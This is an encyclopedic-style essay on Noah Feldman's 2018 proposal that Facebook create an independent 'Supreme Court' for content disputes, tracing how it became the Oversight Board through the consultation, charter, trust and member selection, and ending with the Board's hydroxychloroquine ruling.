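# Noah Feldman and the idea of a "Supreme Court" for Facebook

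## The 2018 proposal and how Facebook adopted it

In January 2018 Noah Feldman, a professor of constitutional law at Harvard Law School, proposed that Facebook (the company now called Meta) create an independent body, modelled on a supreme court, to settle its hardest disputes over what users may post. Facebook took Feldman on as an adviser, announced a plan along these lines in November 2018 and launched the Oversight Board in 2020. The Board can overrule the company, including its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on whether a particular post stays up.

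### Who decided before 2018

Content moderation means reviewing users' posts and deciding whether to keep them up or take them down. Facebook does this under its Community Standards, its rules on subjects such as hate speech, nudity and graphic violence. American law leaves the company largely free to write these rules. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from most civil liability for their users' speech.

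Kate Klonick's *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020) reports that until early 2010 a few dozen people moderated all of Facebook using a one-page list of things to delete and a general understanding that they should remove whatever made them feel bad "in your gut". Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, followed the Board's creation from inside Facebook. Dave Willner, who joined Facebook's safety team in late 2008, and his supervisor, Jud Hoffman, replaced the list with public Community Standards and a 15,000-word internal document on how to enforce them. Facebook kept the detailed rules secret until April 2018.

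By then users were flagging millions of posts a week. Moderators, some employees and some contractors, judged each flagged post against the Standards in call centres around the world. A small group of staff in Silicon Valley wrote the Standards, and the most prominent disputes went up to senior management, including Zuckerberg. Users could not appeal when Facebook wrongly removed a post, because the appeals system covered only suspended accounts and removed pages. To get a post back, they had to know someone at the company, find an advocacy group with contacts there, or attract enough press attention.

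In September 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed the picture, probably because of the child's nudity, and suspended Egeland's account. The newspaper *Aftenposten* printed an open letter to Zuckerberg on its front page, and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, conceded that the company did not always get such decisions right. Klonick treats the affair as a turning point inside Facebook, where staff came to see that a generally sensible rule could produce an indefensible result when it ignored an image's context.

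Other critics complained that Facebook left too much up. Russian agents had used the platform to try to sway the 2016 US presidential election. In Myanmar, people used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, during a military campaign that the United Nations' human rights chief called a "textbook example of ethnic cleansing". According to Lawfare's *The Supreme Court of Facebook* (2018), UN investigators singled out Facebook in March 2018 for its part in the violence. That month Facebook also acknowledged that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm, had improperly obtained the data of 87 million users. Facebook therefore faced demands to remove both more and less, and the same few executives made the final decisions.

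### Feldman and the memo

Feldman came to the proposal from constitutional law and had no background in the technology business. He teaches the First Amendment at Harvard, and in 2017 he published *The Three Lives of James Madison*, a biography of the chief designer of the US Constitution. He had also helped draft Iraq's interim constitution under the American occupation and worked on constitutional design in Tunisia after the Arab Spring.

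In January 2018, Feldman presented an essay, "The New Free Speech", to colleagues, according to a 2020 profile in Harvard Magazine. He asked how free expression could survive on platforms whose owners can legally censor as they please. Courts could not impose the First Amendment on those owners, so he concluded that the companies would have to find ways to protect free expression themselves.

Feldman described the origin of his proposal to Facebook in a 2020 webinar on the Board's design, hosted at Oxford by GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. He was visiting Stanford to speak about Madison at a law seminar, and he was also talking with people at Facebook about content moderation. He was staying in Menlo Park at the home of Sandberg, a friend from college. He connected the two subjects on a long bicycle ride in the hills behind Palo Alto. Klonick's *New Yorker* article *Inside the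 Making of Facebook's Supreme Court* (2021) quotes him as saying, "it suddenly hit me: Facebook needs a Supreme Court." He went back to the house and wrote the idea up.

Klonick has a copy of the memo, dated 30 January 2018, and its best-known passages are the ones she quotes in that article. Feldman argued that social media companies should build "quasi-legal systems" to weigh difficult questions of free expression. The people deciding cases could cite judicial opinions from different countries, and if they did the job well, he wrote, "real courts would eventually cite Facebook and Google opinions in return". The mention of Google suggests that he was thinking of an institution that several companies might adopt. He told readers uneasy about a corporation running a court that national legal systems had themselves "evolved from more private courts administered by notables or religious authorities".

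That last argument shows that private courts are nothing new and that people came to respect some of them, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a court that a company sets up to judge its own decisions. The memo's prediction about real courts citing Facebook's opinions depends on that respect.

Feldman gave the memo to Sandberg, who showed it to Zuckerberg. According to a June 2019 article by Harvard Law School, Facebook was intrigued, asked Feldman to advise it and eventually asked for a white paper. In its report on the public consultation about the Board, Facebook (2019) listed two papers by Feldman, "A Supreme Court for Facebook" (January 2018) and "Facebook Supreme Court: A Governance Solution" (March 2018). The second is probably the white paper the company requested.

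The short extracts in Facebook's report suggest that by March the idea had become more practical. Feldman wanted to add the new body on top of the company's existing rule-making, review and internal appeals, and to reserve it for "truly unusual and difficult cases". It would give interested parties a chance to be heard. He expected the process to refine the arguments in hard cases and to make Facebook's decisions more open to revision.

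### From the memo to the announcement

Zuckerberg first raised the idea in public on 2 April 2018, in an interview with Ezra Klein of the news site Vox. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg floated a Supreme Court for Facebook* (2018) reports that Klein had asked whether Zuckerberg's control of the company made him less accountable. Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook lacked a proper way to appeal moderation decisions, and said that in the long run he wanted an independent one. Facebook's staff would decide first, and users could then seek a second opinion from a structure "almost like a Supreme Court", whose members would not work for the company and would make the final judgment.

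This came about two months after the memo, but also within weeks of the Cambridge Analytica disclosure and the UN investigators' criticism over Myanmar. Feldman had proposed a way to do outside review at a time when Zuckerberg badly needed something to offer. Later in April, Facebook published its detailed moderation rules and began letting users appeal the removal of some kinds of posts, though only to the company itself.

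Accountable Tech, a campaign group critical of Facebook, writes in the timeline of *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020) that Zuckerberg "embraces" Feldman's white paper in January 2018. Other accounts describe a slower process, with serious resistance near the end.

In November 2018, at Zuckerberg's invitation, Feldman gave a short presentation to Facebook's board of directors. "I didn't feel like I was convincing my audience," he told Klonick. As he remembered it, some directors doubted that such a body would do enough for the company's legitimacy, meaning the public's readiness to accept its decisions as rightful. Others worried that it might make decisions that went against Facebook's business interests. Reassuring one group would make the other more worried, because a body that could never hurt the company would hardly persuade anyone that Facebook had given up power.

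A few minutes into the discussion, Zuckerberg told the directors that he spent a huge share of his time deciding whether individual high-profile posts should come down, and asked whether experts wouldn't be better at it. The proposal, which was meant to limit his power over speech, remained controversial. But Facebook's corporate structure lets him act without the directors' agreement, and soon afterwards he ordered the project to go ahead. Feldman described himself as "kind of stunned" by the decision.

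Zuckerberg announced the plan publicly on 15 November in a long post titled "A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement". He wrote that Facebook would set up an independent body by the end of 2019, and that its decisions on users' appeals would be "transparent and binding". He said the body would prevent too much decision-making from being concentrated in Facebook's own teams, create accountability, and assure users that the company was not deciding for commercial reasons. He no longer used the words "Supreme Court". He left it to a public consultation to work out how to choose the members, keep them independent and select cases from potentially millions of requests.

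### How far the idea was Feldman's

Harvard Law School says Feldman "first proposed" the idea, and Klonick attributes it to him without qualification in the *New Yorker*. But in her earlier law-review article, she calls the idea of independent outside review "important but not new" and says that while Feldman was making his case, the concept was "also in the works at the company".

Outside review had other advocates. Klonick names Rebecca MacKinnon, who published *Consent of the Networked* in 2012, as one of the first writers to document how outside groups might influence the private governance of the internet. In 2017 Zuckerberg held several dinners at his home where academics and advocates discussed what Facebook could do better. One guest, the information scholar Sarah T. Roberts, also helped draft the Santa Clara Principles, a 2018 statement on content moderation that the Electronic Frontier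 Foundation and other civil-liberties groups joined. The Principles call on platforms to publish figures on removals, notify users whose posts they take down and offer a "meaningful opportunity for timely appeal". For the longer term, the Principles recommend "independent external review processes". Article 19, a free-expression organisation, has proposed a "Social Media Council" that would serve the whole industry instead of a single company.

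According to Klonick, Zuckerberg had for a few years before the memo considered a "legislative model" in which users might elect representatives to Facebook. The company had already tried direct votes on its policies in 2009, and 0.32 per cent of users took part in the first one. After seeing the memo, Zuckerberg came to think a court was the better first step.

The claim that Facebook was already working on the concept rests on weaker evidence. Klonick's source is an interview with Brent Harris, a consultant whom Facebook hired in January 2018 and who later led the team that built the Board. Harris told her that Facebook began building the team that month. His account shows that the project predated Zuckerberg's November 2018 order, as does a meeting on the subject that Facebook held with legal scholars and human-rights experts at its headquarters in October. But his account is not evidence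 that anyone at the company had a court in mind before Feldman suggested one.

The exact dates might help, but the sources disagree about them. If Feldman wrote the memo on 30 January, the date Klonick gives, then Facebook had probably hired Harris before Zuckerberg saw it. Facebook's report dates the memo to 1 January, so Zuckerberg could have seen it before Facebook hired Harris. Allan Dafoe, who introduced Feldman at the 2020 webinar, placed both the visit to Sandberg and the idea in 2017, just after Feldman had finished the Madison biography. Feldman could have taken the ride in late 2017 and written the memo in January, but that conflicts with Klonick's version, in which he wrote the idea up as soon as he got back, in 2018. Feldman had also talked with Facebook staff about moderation earlier, so either side could have picked up ideas from the other.

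Feldman's clearest contribution was the design. The Santa Clara Principles recommend external review but don't describe an institution to carry it out, and Zuckerberg's own model was a legislature. Feldman proposed a court that would hear the parties and explain its rulings. Facebook acknowledged his influence in the 2019 report, writing that Zuckerberg's April remark referred to Feldman's metaphor and that "core features" of Feldman's white paper remained in the plan even after public feedback had changed it. Feldman also had access to the company's leadership that other advocates of outside review mostly lacked. Klonick says that his friendship with Sandberg was how he got the company to listen.

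## Why Feldman chose a constitutional court as the model

Feldman chose a court because of what he thinks constitutions are for. In his 2020 talk for GovAI, he described constitutional design as managing "complex social conflicts through the creation of governance institutions". People who disagree deeply still need common rules, so they set up institutions whose decisions they can accept even when they lose.

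Disputes over speech on Facebook fit that description. People disagree about what counts as hate speech, how much of it a platform should tolerate for the sake of free expression, and which pictures of the human body violate someone's dignity. Feldman said he was "not a relativist" and thought such questions could have right answers. But reasonable people and whole societies answer them differently, and a global platform applies one set of rules to them all. He thought it made "almost no sense" for a few executives to have the last word. His example was Donald Trump, then president, using Facebook to criticise Black Lives Matter protesters. Zuckerberg had to decide whether the words were a threat to safety or part of an election campaign that the platform should not obstruct.

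Governments have the same problem as Facebook. In the PBS interview *Noah Feldman on a “Supreme Court” for Facebook* (October 2019), Feldman said that governments want free expression, know that it needs limits, and do not trust their legislatures to decide each dispute afresh. Over the past fifty or sixty years, liberal democracies have relied heavily on constitutional courts to decide these disputes. Such a court is independent of the government and tests its decisions against basic principles.

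Feldman then argued that this device can be used outside states. He told the GovAI audience that hardly anyone had tried it inside a company because people assume that public institutions suit governments and that businesses need something else. He called that divide "artificial". He preferred to ask what an institution does well and badly in its original setting, then adapt it to keep some of the benefits with fewer of the drawbacks.

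The comparison with a constitutional court is the least secure step in Feldman's argument. Constitutional courts work alongside elected legislatures and apply a text that the government usually cannot rewrite alone, whereas Facebook had no elected legislature and could rewrite its own rules. Feldman presented applying the model to Facebook as an experiment that should produce some legitimacy but might not.

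### What Feldman took from constitutional courts

He started with independence. The judges must not answer to whoever made the first decision, which on Facebook means the company. In the PBS interview, he explained that a company in particular needs this check because it wants to keep its customers happy. Almost everyone supports free speech in the abstract, but people who see a sentence they hate will naturally press Facebook to remove it, and the company will tend to give in. An outside body has no customers to lose, so it can hold the company to its stated commitment to expression.

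Feldman had made this case from the beginning. In his January 2018 memo, quoted by the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek (2024) in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, he warned that platforms were limiting speech "to satisfy engaged, committed advocacy groups" and called for "an effective counterweight to censorship". When Zuckerberg presented the plan to the public, he put more stress on procedure, above all on the body's independence.

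The argument addresses only censorship, though. Feldman himself told PBS that the whole world would have liked Facebook to act faster in Myanmar, and a counterweight to censorship would not have helped there. If a company can err by leaving posts up as well as by removing them, its court has to be able to correct both mistakes.

The judges also need stated principles, or they would replace Zuckerberg's preferences with their own. In Feldman's scheme, the Community Standards resemble ordinary law, and a short list of values that Facebook has published ranks above them. He said these values "function effectively as a set of constitutional values". International legal principles would inform the results without dictating them. Free Press' *Facebook Oversight Board Comments* (2019) had objected that people go to court to vindicate their rights, and that Facebook had never explained what rights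 its users had. "A judiciary cannot meaningfully operate in this fog," the advocacy group wrote. The published values partly meet this objection because they give judges something to reason from. But the company wrote the list itself, and a value such as safety does not define what a user is entitled to.

Because the values conflict, the judges have to balance them openly. For example, Facebook's 2019 consultation workshops used the case of a user who had posted a list of male academics accused of sexual misconduct. The post offered no proof and could have damaged the men's careers, but it was part of a protest movement against behaviour that institutions had often ignored. Facebook left it up because it gave more weight to "voice". A court reaching the same result would have to explain why the public importance of the list outweighed the harm to the men, and its explanation would guide the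 next case. Feldman did not expect balancing to yield one correct answer. In the memo, he wrote that there was "no magic-bullet solution", and that constitutional courts earn credit by facing hard cases openly and deciding them on principle.

That credit depends on the judges publishing their reasons. Facebook could have chosen a less public kind of outside review, since many platforms, as Douek notes, have safety councils that advise them in private. Publication lets the losing side check how the judges weighed its interests and makes it harder for the judges to treat similar cases differently. Feldman also relied on publication for something that states normally get from elections.

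### Why a court and not a vote

According to Feldman, Zuckerberg and his staff had long assumed that giving up power meant giving it to users, and they kept running into the familiar problems with voting. Feldman thought they liked the idea of a court because it offered "devolution, without democratization".

Facebook had already tried democratization with user votes. It introduced them in 2009, Klonick writes, after critics attacked it for quietly changing its terms so it could keep the data of people who had deleted their accounts. According to Chander's *A Facebook Supreme Court?* (2019), a proposed change went to a vote if it drew comments from at least 7,000 users, and the result bound Facebook only if 30 per cent of active users took part. Turnout in the first vote was 0.32 per cent.

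In the last vote, in December 2012, Facebook asked users whether it could share data with Instagram, which it had recently bought, and whether it could abolish the votes. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 88 per cent opposed the changes. But Facebook had about a billion users by then, so a binding result would have required some 300 million voters. Turnout was roughly 0.07 per cent, and Facebook ended the system after three votes.

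Feldman called the experiment "an utter disaster". Besides the low turnout, he pointed to capture, in which a small group with a strong interest organises while everyone else stays away. He also worried about frivolous voting, which he and his colleagues at Facebook summed up as "Boaty McBoatface", the winning entry in an online poll to name a British polar research ship. Someone who votes online is barely affected by a silly result, so a joke can easily win.

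He also mentioned cycling, a problem in voting theory. Suppose users must choose whether to keep, label or remove a post, and they split into three equal groups. One group ranks the options keep, label, remove; another ranks them label, remove, keep; and the last ranks them remove, keep, label. Two thirds then prefer keeping to labelling, two thirds prefer labelling to removing, and two thirds prefer removing to keeping, so whichever option wins, a majority would prefer a different one.

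The referendums are weaker evidence than Feldman suggested. Facebook set a threshold that practically no vote could reach, which gave users little reason to take part. Those who did vote in 2012 voted seriously, and Facebook was free to ignore them. The referendums also tested only one kind of democracy. Participants in Facebook's consultation suggested choosing the new body's members by lottery from among users. A lottery doesn't depend on turnout, leaves no room for joke ballots and is hard for an organised group to capture.

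Chander has a better argument against voting on individual posts. If users voted on whether a controversial post should stay, they would probably decide by whether they liked it rather than whether it broke the rules, and unpopular minorities would suffer most. That is a strong reason to have something like a court decide cases, but it doesn't settle whether users should help write the rules or choose the judges.

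### Reasons in place of elections

Feldman argued that democracies have ways besides mass voting to make power legitimate where voting works badly, and he named two: giving reasons openly and exposing decisions to intense public criticism. When decision-makers publish what they did and why, journalists and advocacy groups can attack weak reasoning, and the public can follow the argument. Feldman did not claim that a court would be democratic in the ordinary sense. He used "legitimate" as philosophers do, to describe decisions that people ought to accept, whether or not they actually do.

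Facebook reached a similar conclusion in its own research, which compared oversight bodies ranging from hospital review boards to international courts. It found that all of them involved trade-offs. It concluded that explaining decisions clearly could matter as much as the decisions themselves, and that giving reasons publicly would be central to the new body's legitimacy.

Feldman's example was Brexit. He argued that many British voters saw European regulation as opaque and therefore hard to criticise in detail, which helped the Leave campaign portray it as illegitimate. The example supports his claim that secrecy can destroy legitimacy. It is less useful for judging whether openness can create legitimacy without elections, because Leave campaigners also complained that the regulators were undemocratic, and better explanations from Brussels would not have removed that complaint.

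### One court for the whole world

A court that balances values also has to decide whose values to weigh. Allan Dafoe, who chaired the GovAI event, asked why Facebook had not set up separate bodies for different regions or cultures. Feldman accepted that the differences were real, saying that clothes that suit a beach in San Jose would be out of place on the main street of Jeddah at prayer time.

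Participants at the consultation workshops considered a yearbook photograph of a smiling girl with a cartoon thought bubble reading "Kill All Men", which Facebook had removed as hate speech. Klonick reports that 60 per cent of those in New York voted to restore it, compared with 40 per cent in Nairobi. The participants were invited guests, not a representative sample of either country, but any single ruling would have gone against most participants at one of the two workshops.

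Feldman objected to regional bodies mainly because nobody could draw the boundaries. People within a culture disagree. Some Saudi women do not want to wear the hijab, while others find it liberating, and a regional court would have to declare one of these views the local standard. Letting the largest group set the rules for everyone would be no easier to defend. Feldman told Facebook staff that Muslims were the platform's largest single interest group, and asked whether their views should govern everyone else if they agreed on something. He said Facebook eventually decided that dividing up the world would be harder than finding standards for all of it.

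Facebook also preferred uniform rules for commercial and ideological reasons. In the PBS interview, Feldman said that the company wanted to be a "global community", which would be hard without standard rules. He thought it reasonable, though, for Facebook to respect the somewhat different speech laws of countries such as Germany.

These arguments work well against regional courts but less well against communities that users choose for themselves. Dafoe wondered whether an algorithm could find clusters of users who might govern themselves. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto responding to the talk, wanted smaller communities in which people would feel "reflected and respected". Chander identifies a drawback in a similar system on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run discussions. He <!-- -->notes that with many small authorities, a post that breaks the rules may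 just reappear elsewhere on the platform.

### Scale, elites and representation

Hadfield's broader criticism was that a supreme court is remote from ordinary users. She put the number of pieces of content Facebook removed in 2019 at roughly eight billion. Courts are slow and expensive, and most people never get near one, so their rulings are "little pinholes of light" in a very large space. She also argued that norms hold a society together only when they are rooted in the lives of ordinary people, and that a small elite would struggle to create such norms.

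Feldman has a reasonable answer to the problem of scale. He had always reserved the court for unusual and difficult cases, and Hadfield acknowledged that Feldman wasn't offering a remedy for every complaint. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, wrote in the consultation report that the body could not hear even thousands of requests, whether it had 40 members or 400. Douek also expected the Board to hear too few cases to give individuals due process, and saw its value elsewhere. She made this argument in a 2019 article, whose abstract appears in Media Law Resource Center's *Content Moderation and the Oversight Board* (2023).

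The Board has ruled on very few of Meta's content decisions. Douek reports that Meta acted on about 35.6 million pieces of content a day in late 2022, while the Board received an average of 3,537 appeals a day that year, or about one for every 10,000 actions. The Board issued 45 decisions in its first three years. National supreme courts also hear few cases, but lower courts apply their rulings to other cases. Feldman's answer therefore depends on Facebook applying the Board's rulings beyond the cases it hears.

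Feldman conceded the point about elites, calling Hadfield's concern "completely correct", but argued that nobody has a good alternative. Thinkers since Plato and Aristotle have tried to work out how a mass public can take a real part in decisions, and established democracies still struggle with it. Hadfield suggested using machine-learning models to infer users' norms from their reactions on a huge scale. Feldman was doubtful but curious, and thought it would be hard to turn a mass of reactions into an argument about which rules are legitimate.

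This reply does not answer the objection, because the difficulty of full participation does not rule out greater participation. The Board has since invited public comments on its cases, and Douek counts 9,666 in the dispute over Trump's suspension from Facebook. That number was exceptional. In the second half of 2023, the Board received 245 comments across all its cases. Most comments come from wealthier and English-speaking regions.

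John Samples of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked whom the judges would represent. Feldman's 2018 plan had described the top tier as people of national or international reputation, including some retired judges or former government lawyers, from a broad range of political views and cultures. Samples agreed that legal expertise would help users to accept the body, but he pointed out that the US Supreme Court does not rely on expertise alone. Its justices are unelected, but they apply a constitution that Americans debated and ratified, and they work beside an elected president and Congress. Facebook's Community Standards were written by its staff and not ratified by users.

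Users agree to Facebook's rules when they join. In another post for the Cato Institute, Samples compared them to Americans born after 1789, who also found their constitution already in place. But those Americans can vote for people who will change the law, while a dissatisfied Facebook user can only complain or leave. Samples doubted that the threat of leaving would satisfy many people as a form of representation. He expected direct elections to have low turnout and thought members nominated by interest groups would hold untypical views. He found the jury a more promising precedent. Experts might judge guilt more accurately, but ordinary jurors help keep the law in line with the community's sense of justice.

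Some participants in Facebook's consultation had an answer to Samples: "the board is not a parliament", and each member should serve all users instead of a constituency. That describes how a conscientious judge should behave but gives users no say over who the judges are. Well-argued rulings don't make up for this. They can show that the judges applied Facebook's values fairly, but not why users should be bound by values that Facebook chose.

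For this reason Douek compares the Board to courts under authoritarian governments. These governments may allow judges real independence, because a respected court gives them legitimacy and spares them from deciding controversial questions themselves, but they keep the court away from the matters they care about most. Feldman took his model from countries where the public can vote out the government that the court restrains, whereas Facebook's users cannot vote out Zuckerberg.

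## How the proposal became the Oversight Board

Zuckerberg's November 2018 announcement left most of the design open. A team inside Facebook settled it over the next fourteen months in a charter, a trust agreement and bylaws. Facebook named the first members in May 2020 and began accepting appeals that October. The Board published its first decisions on 28 January 2021, more than a year after Zuckerberg's promised date for setting it up.

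### Feldman's part and Facebook's

Facebook wrote in its consultation report that Feldman had advised it on the Board "throughout its development". Brent Harris, who led the team, called him an "advisor on the Oversight Board" in a June 2019 post, *Global Feedback and Input on the Facebook Oversight Board for Content Decisions*. The post also announced a video of Zuckerberg discussing governance with Feldman and Jenny Martinez, the dean of Stanford Law School.

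It is much harder to find out what Feldman advised. Neither document names a clause he drafted or a decision he changed. Klonick's *New Yorker* article does not mention him after his November 2018 presentation to the corporate board. He may still have had influence in conversations she did not witness, but the choices she describes came from Facebook's staff and executives, sometimes after arguments with outside experts.

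The final design does match one specific recommendation in Feldman's 2018 papers, that Facebook adopt a single, concise, public "values commitment". Shortly before publishing the charter, Facebook revised its values, putting "voice" first and listing authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity as grounds for limiting it. Participants in the consultation had also asked for something like a constitution, so Feldman may not have been the deciding influence even on this point.

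Harris's core team had about a dozen employees, some of them from the United Nations, the Obama White House and the Justice Department. Harris reported to Nick Clegg, who reported to Zuckerberg. Team members told Klonick that Zuckerberg was editing the charter himself to make it "more approachable". He also read memos and reviewed possible members. Clegg was reluctant to give the Board sensitive topics early on and hoped for a "relatively uncontroversial period" first.

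### The consultation

Facebook published a draft charter on 28 January 2019, built around eleven questions, and spent the next five months asking outsiders to help answer them. It held six two-day workshops, in Singapore, Delhi, Nairobi, Mexico City, New York and Berlin, as well as 22 smaller roundtables. More than 650 people from 88 countries attended these events. Staff spoke individually with over 250 people, and another 1,206 answered a public online questionnaire.

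The Singapore workshop began awkwardly. According to Klonick, Facebook expected its guests to say what they wanted from the Board, while the guests expected Facebook to explain what the Board was. Staff then devised exercises that they used at every later workshop. Each table acted as a panel, read a difficult case alongside the Community Standards, voted, argued and voted again. Facebook employees watched for people who listened well and could change their minds, because the company was also looking for Board members. Some participants in Singapore, Nairobi and Delhi refused to sign Facebook's non-disclosure agreements to protest its lack of transparency.

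Above all, participants wanted the Board to be independent from Facebook, and many suggested that a separate trust pay its members. In the questionnaire, 76 per cent preferred that the Board spend more time on each case rather than decide more cases. Human-rights groups wanted it to apply international human rights law, while others objected that countries interpret that law differently. Participants also wanted the Board to examine matters beyond individual posts, including political advertising and the ranking of the news feed.

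In the same questionnaire, 95 per cent of respondents said the Board should be allowed to recommend changes to Facebook's rules. The figure does not measure how many wanted the recommendations to be binding. Zoe Darmé, who oversaw the consultation, told Klonick that people "wanted the board to have real power over the company". Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages cannot be generalised to all users.

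The consultation changed the design. In June 2019 the team was leaning against a rule that every panel include someone from the region concerned, partly because nobody could say how local that person had to be. By August the team had restored the rule because participants kept asking for it. People at all six workshops also proposed that an outside committee choose the board's members, but Facebook was less accommodating about this, replying that it would then have to choose the committee.

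### The charter and the trust

Facebook published the final charter on 17 September 2019, along with *Charter for the Oversight Board*, a comparison of the draft, the feedback and the final text. Under the charter, the Board decides whether Facebook's treatment of a post was consistent with the company's content policies and values. It must pay "particular attention" to human rights norms protecting free expression. Panels try to reach consensus but can decide by majority, and they must explain each decision in plain language. If most of the full Board objects to a panel's draft decision, a new panel hears the case.

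In a letter about the charter, published by Facebook (2019), Zuckerberg called the company's commitment to free expression "paramount". The charter describes free expression as a fundamental human right, but Klonick points out that it does not guarantee that right to users. Facebook can rewrite its Community Standards and values on its own, but changing the charter requires the company's consent and the approval of a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Board.

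The team created a trust under Delaware law so that Facebook would not pay the Board's judges directly. Facebook announced on 12 December 2019 that it would give the trust an initial $130 million, enough for about six years. The team had considered annual funding, which would have let Facebook review the Board's usefulness but made the Board dependent on Facebook's approval. It had also considered a permanent endowment, which risked funding a failed institution forever. The grant is irrevocable, so Facebook cannot take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but it leaves open who will pay once the money runs out.

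The trust owns a company that employs the Board's staff and pays its members. The trustees formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking a code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases. Facebook appoints the trustees.

### Choosing the members

Facebook picked the co-chairs, who worked with the company to choose the other members. A committee of the Board would eventually take over the selection, and the charter provided for about forty members. The team had planned for Facebook to step back once it had announced the first eleven to fifteen. But the announcement slipped from December 2019 to January, then March, then May 2020, and officials conceded that the company might stay involved longer.

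Candidates came from the workshops, from civil-rights and political groups, and from a public portal that received thousands of nominations. At a meeting of advisers in August 2019, journalists wanted a Board made up mostly of journalists, and human-rights lawyers wanted one made up of human-rights lawyers. When an adviser suggested letting the first members choose the rest, Lauren Rivera, a professor at Northwestern University's business school, warned that groups left to select themselves "just pick more people that look like them".

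The twenty people named in May 2020 included Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark, Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the *Guardian*, and Tawakkol Karman, a Yemeni activist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. John Samples, who had questioned whom such judges would represent, also joined. Members received six-figure salaries for about fifteen hours of work a week.

Some Facebook employees objected to Michael McConnell, a retired federal judge who had argued before the US Supreme Court that the Boy Scouts could exclude gay people. Trump called Zuckerberg to complain about the Board's composition, especially about Pamela Karlan, a Stanford law professor who had testified against him during his first impeachment. Facebook kept both McConnell and Karlan. At first, Facebook employees sat in on the Board's meetings and practice deliberations. Board members complained that the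 people they were supposed to oversee were teaching them how to do it, and the employees were no longer invited.

### What the Board could not do

In April 2019, Facebook (2019) told the public that the Board could reverse decisions "to allow or remove" posts. The charter likewise allowed appeals both from people whose posts Facebook had removed and from people who had reported a post that Facebook left up. The bylaws of 28 January 2020 limited users' appeals at launch to the removal of individual posts, photos, videos and comments. Users could not appeal decisions to leave content up, advertising decisions or the removal of whole accounts, pages and groups. Facebook could still refer a decision to leave content up to the Board itself.

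Klonick traces these limits to fear inside the company. Employees worried that the Board might make a decision that "killed Facebook", and asked one another what would happen if it abolished the news feed. That fear explains why they wanted a limited Board better than it explains why keep-ups were treated differently from takedowns, since an order to delete one post would hardly threaten the business. Facebook presented the restriction as temporary and said it would be ready for keep-up appeals by mid-2021. But the Board could not hold Facebook to that, because Facebook only had to consult the Board and the trustees before amending the relevant bylaw.

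Facebook had several reasons for making the Board's policy recommendations advisory. Participants in the consultation had argued that the company should remain responsible for its own rules and that the Board might lack the technical knowledge to write them. A binding recommendation might also conflict with the company's legal duties to its shareholders. Darmé said the team had tested a rule-writing Board in simulations, and "people never actually wrote a policy".

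To make the Board's advice harder to ignore, the bylaws required Facebook to answer each recommendation publicly within thirty days. Klonick compares this to "weak-form" judicial review, in which a court can say that a law should change but the legislature has the last word. Facebook may refuse a recommendation as long as it responds, so the arrangement relies on public pressure.

*The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* quotes the original proposal as describing a "quasi-judicial unit with autonomous powers". The table compares Feldman's 2018 proposal with the Board at its launch.

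| Feature | Feldman's proposal | The Board at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Judges who do not answer to the company | A trust pays the members, but Facebook helped choose them and appoints the trustees |
| Binding force | Autonomous power to decide disputes | Rulings bind Facebook on the post in question; policy recommendations do not |
| Published reasons | Judges openly weigh competing values | Written public decisions, with room for dissent, from anonymous panels |
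| Governing principles | A short public commitment to values | Facebook's rules and values, with attention to human rights norms |
| Precedent | Opinions good enough for real courts to cite | Earlier rulings are "highly persuasive" for later panels; Facebook decides whether it can apply them to identical posts |
| Choice of cases | "Truly unusual and difficult cases" | The Board chooses among eligible appeals and referrals, but must hear urgent cases that Facebook sends it |

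The Board came closest to the proposal in publishing the reasons for its decisions, and fell furthest short of it in its power to bind Facebook. Many constitutional courts can strike down a law, but the Board could only overturn how Facebook had applied a rule to a particular post.

### The hydroxychloroquine case

In October 2020 Facebook opened appeals to a random 5 per cent of users and extended them to the rest over the following month. The Board announced on 1 December that it had selected a case about a French post on COVID-19. Facebook had referred the case itself, so it did not go through the new appeals system.

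A user had posted a video and text in October in a public group with more than 500,000 members. The user attacked France's medicines regulator for refusing to authorise the anti-malarial drug hydroxychloroquine combined with the antibiotic azithromycin as a treatment for COVID-19. The user described the combination as a cure promoted by the French professor Didier Raoult, and asked what society had to lose by letting doctors prescribe a "harmless drug" in an emergency. About 50,000 people viewed the post.

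Facebook removed the post under its rule against misinformation that contributes to a risk of imminent physical harm. It argued that no cure existed and that people who believed in one might ignore health advice or medicate themselves. Meta explains in *Case on Hydroxychloroquine, Azithromycin and COVID‑19* that it referred the case because its values of voice and safety were in tension.

Under the bylaws, the case went to a panel of four randomly selected members and one from the region concerned. According to the Oversight Board's published ruling, *Claimed COVID cure*, Facebook gave its reasons in writing and the panel consulted experts. The panel also received eight public comments, four from the United States and Canada, three from Europe and one from the Asia-Pacific region. The user had a chance to submit a statement but did not.

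The panel disagreed at first. A member told Klonick that colleagues who had lived in places with a lot of COVID-19 disinformation supported the removal because they believed a pandemic justified decisive measures. Others worried about censoring someone who was pressing for a change in government policy.

The Board decided that Facebook had not shown that the post met the company's own standard of imminent harm. The drugs required a prescription in France, and the user wanted doctors to be able to prescribe them and was not telling readers to take them on their own. This reasoning is weaker for French speakers elsewhere, who might have been able to get the drugs more easily. The Board recognised this possibility, but held that Facebook had to produce evidence about such readers and had not done so.

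The Board then applied a test from international human rights law, under which a restriction on speech must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary. It found Facebook's rule "inappropriately vague", because the company had not defined "misinformation" and had scattered its COVID-19 policies across its website. Facebook had also failed to explain why it removed the post instead of taking a less drastic step, such as adding context.

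The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post. It also recommended that Facebook gather its health-misinformation rules into one clearly defined Community Standard, use milder measures when harm was not imminent, and publish a report on how it had enforced its rules during the pandemic.

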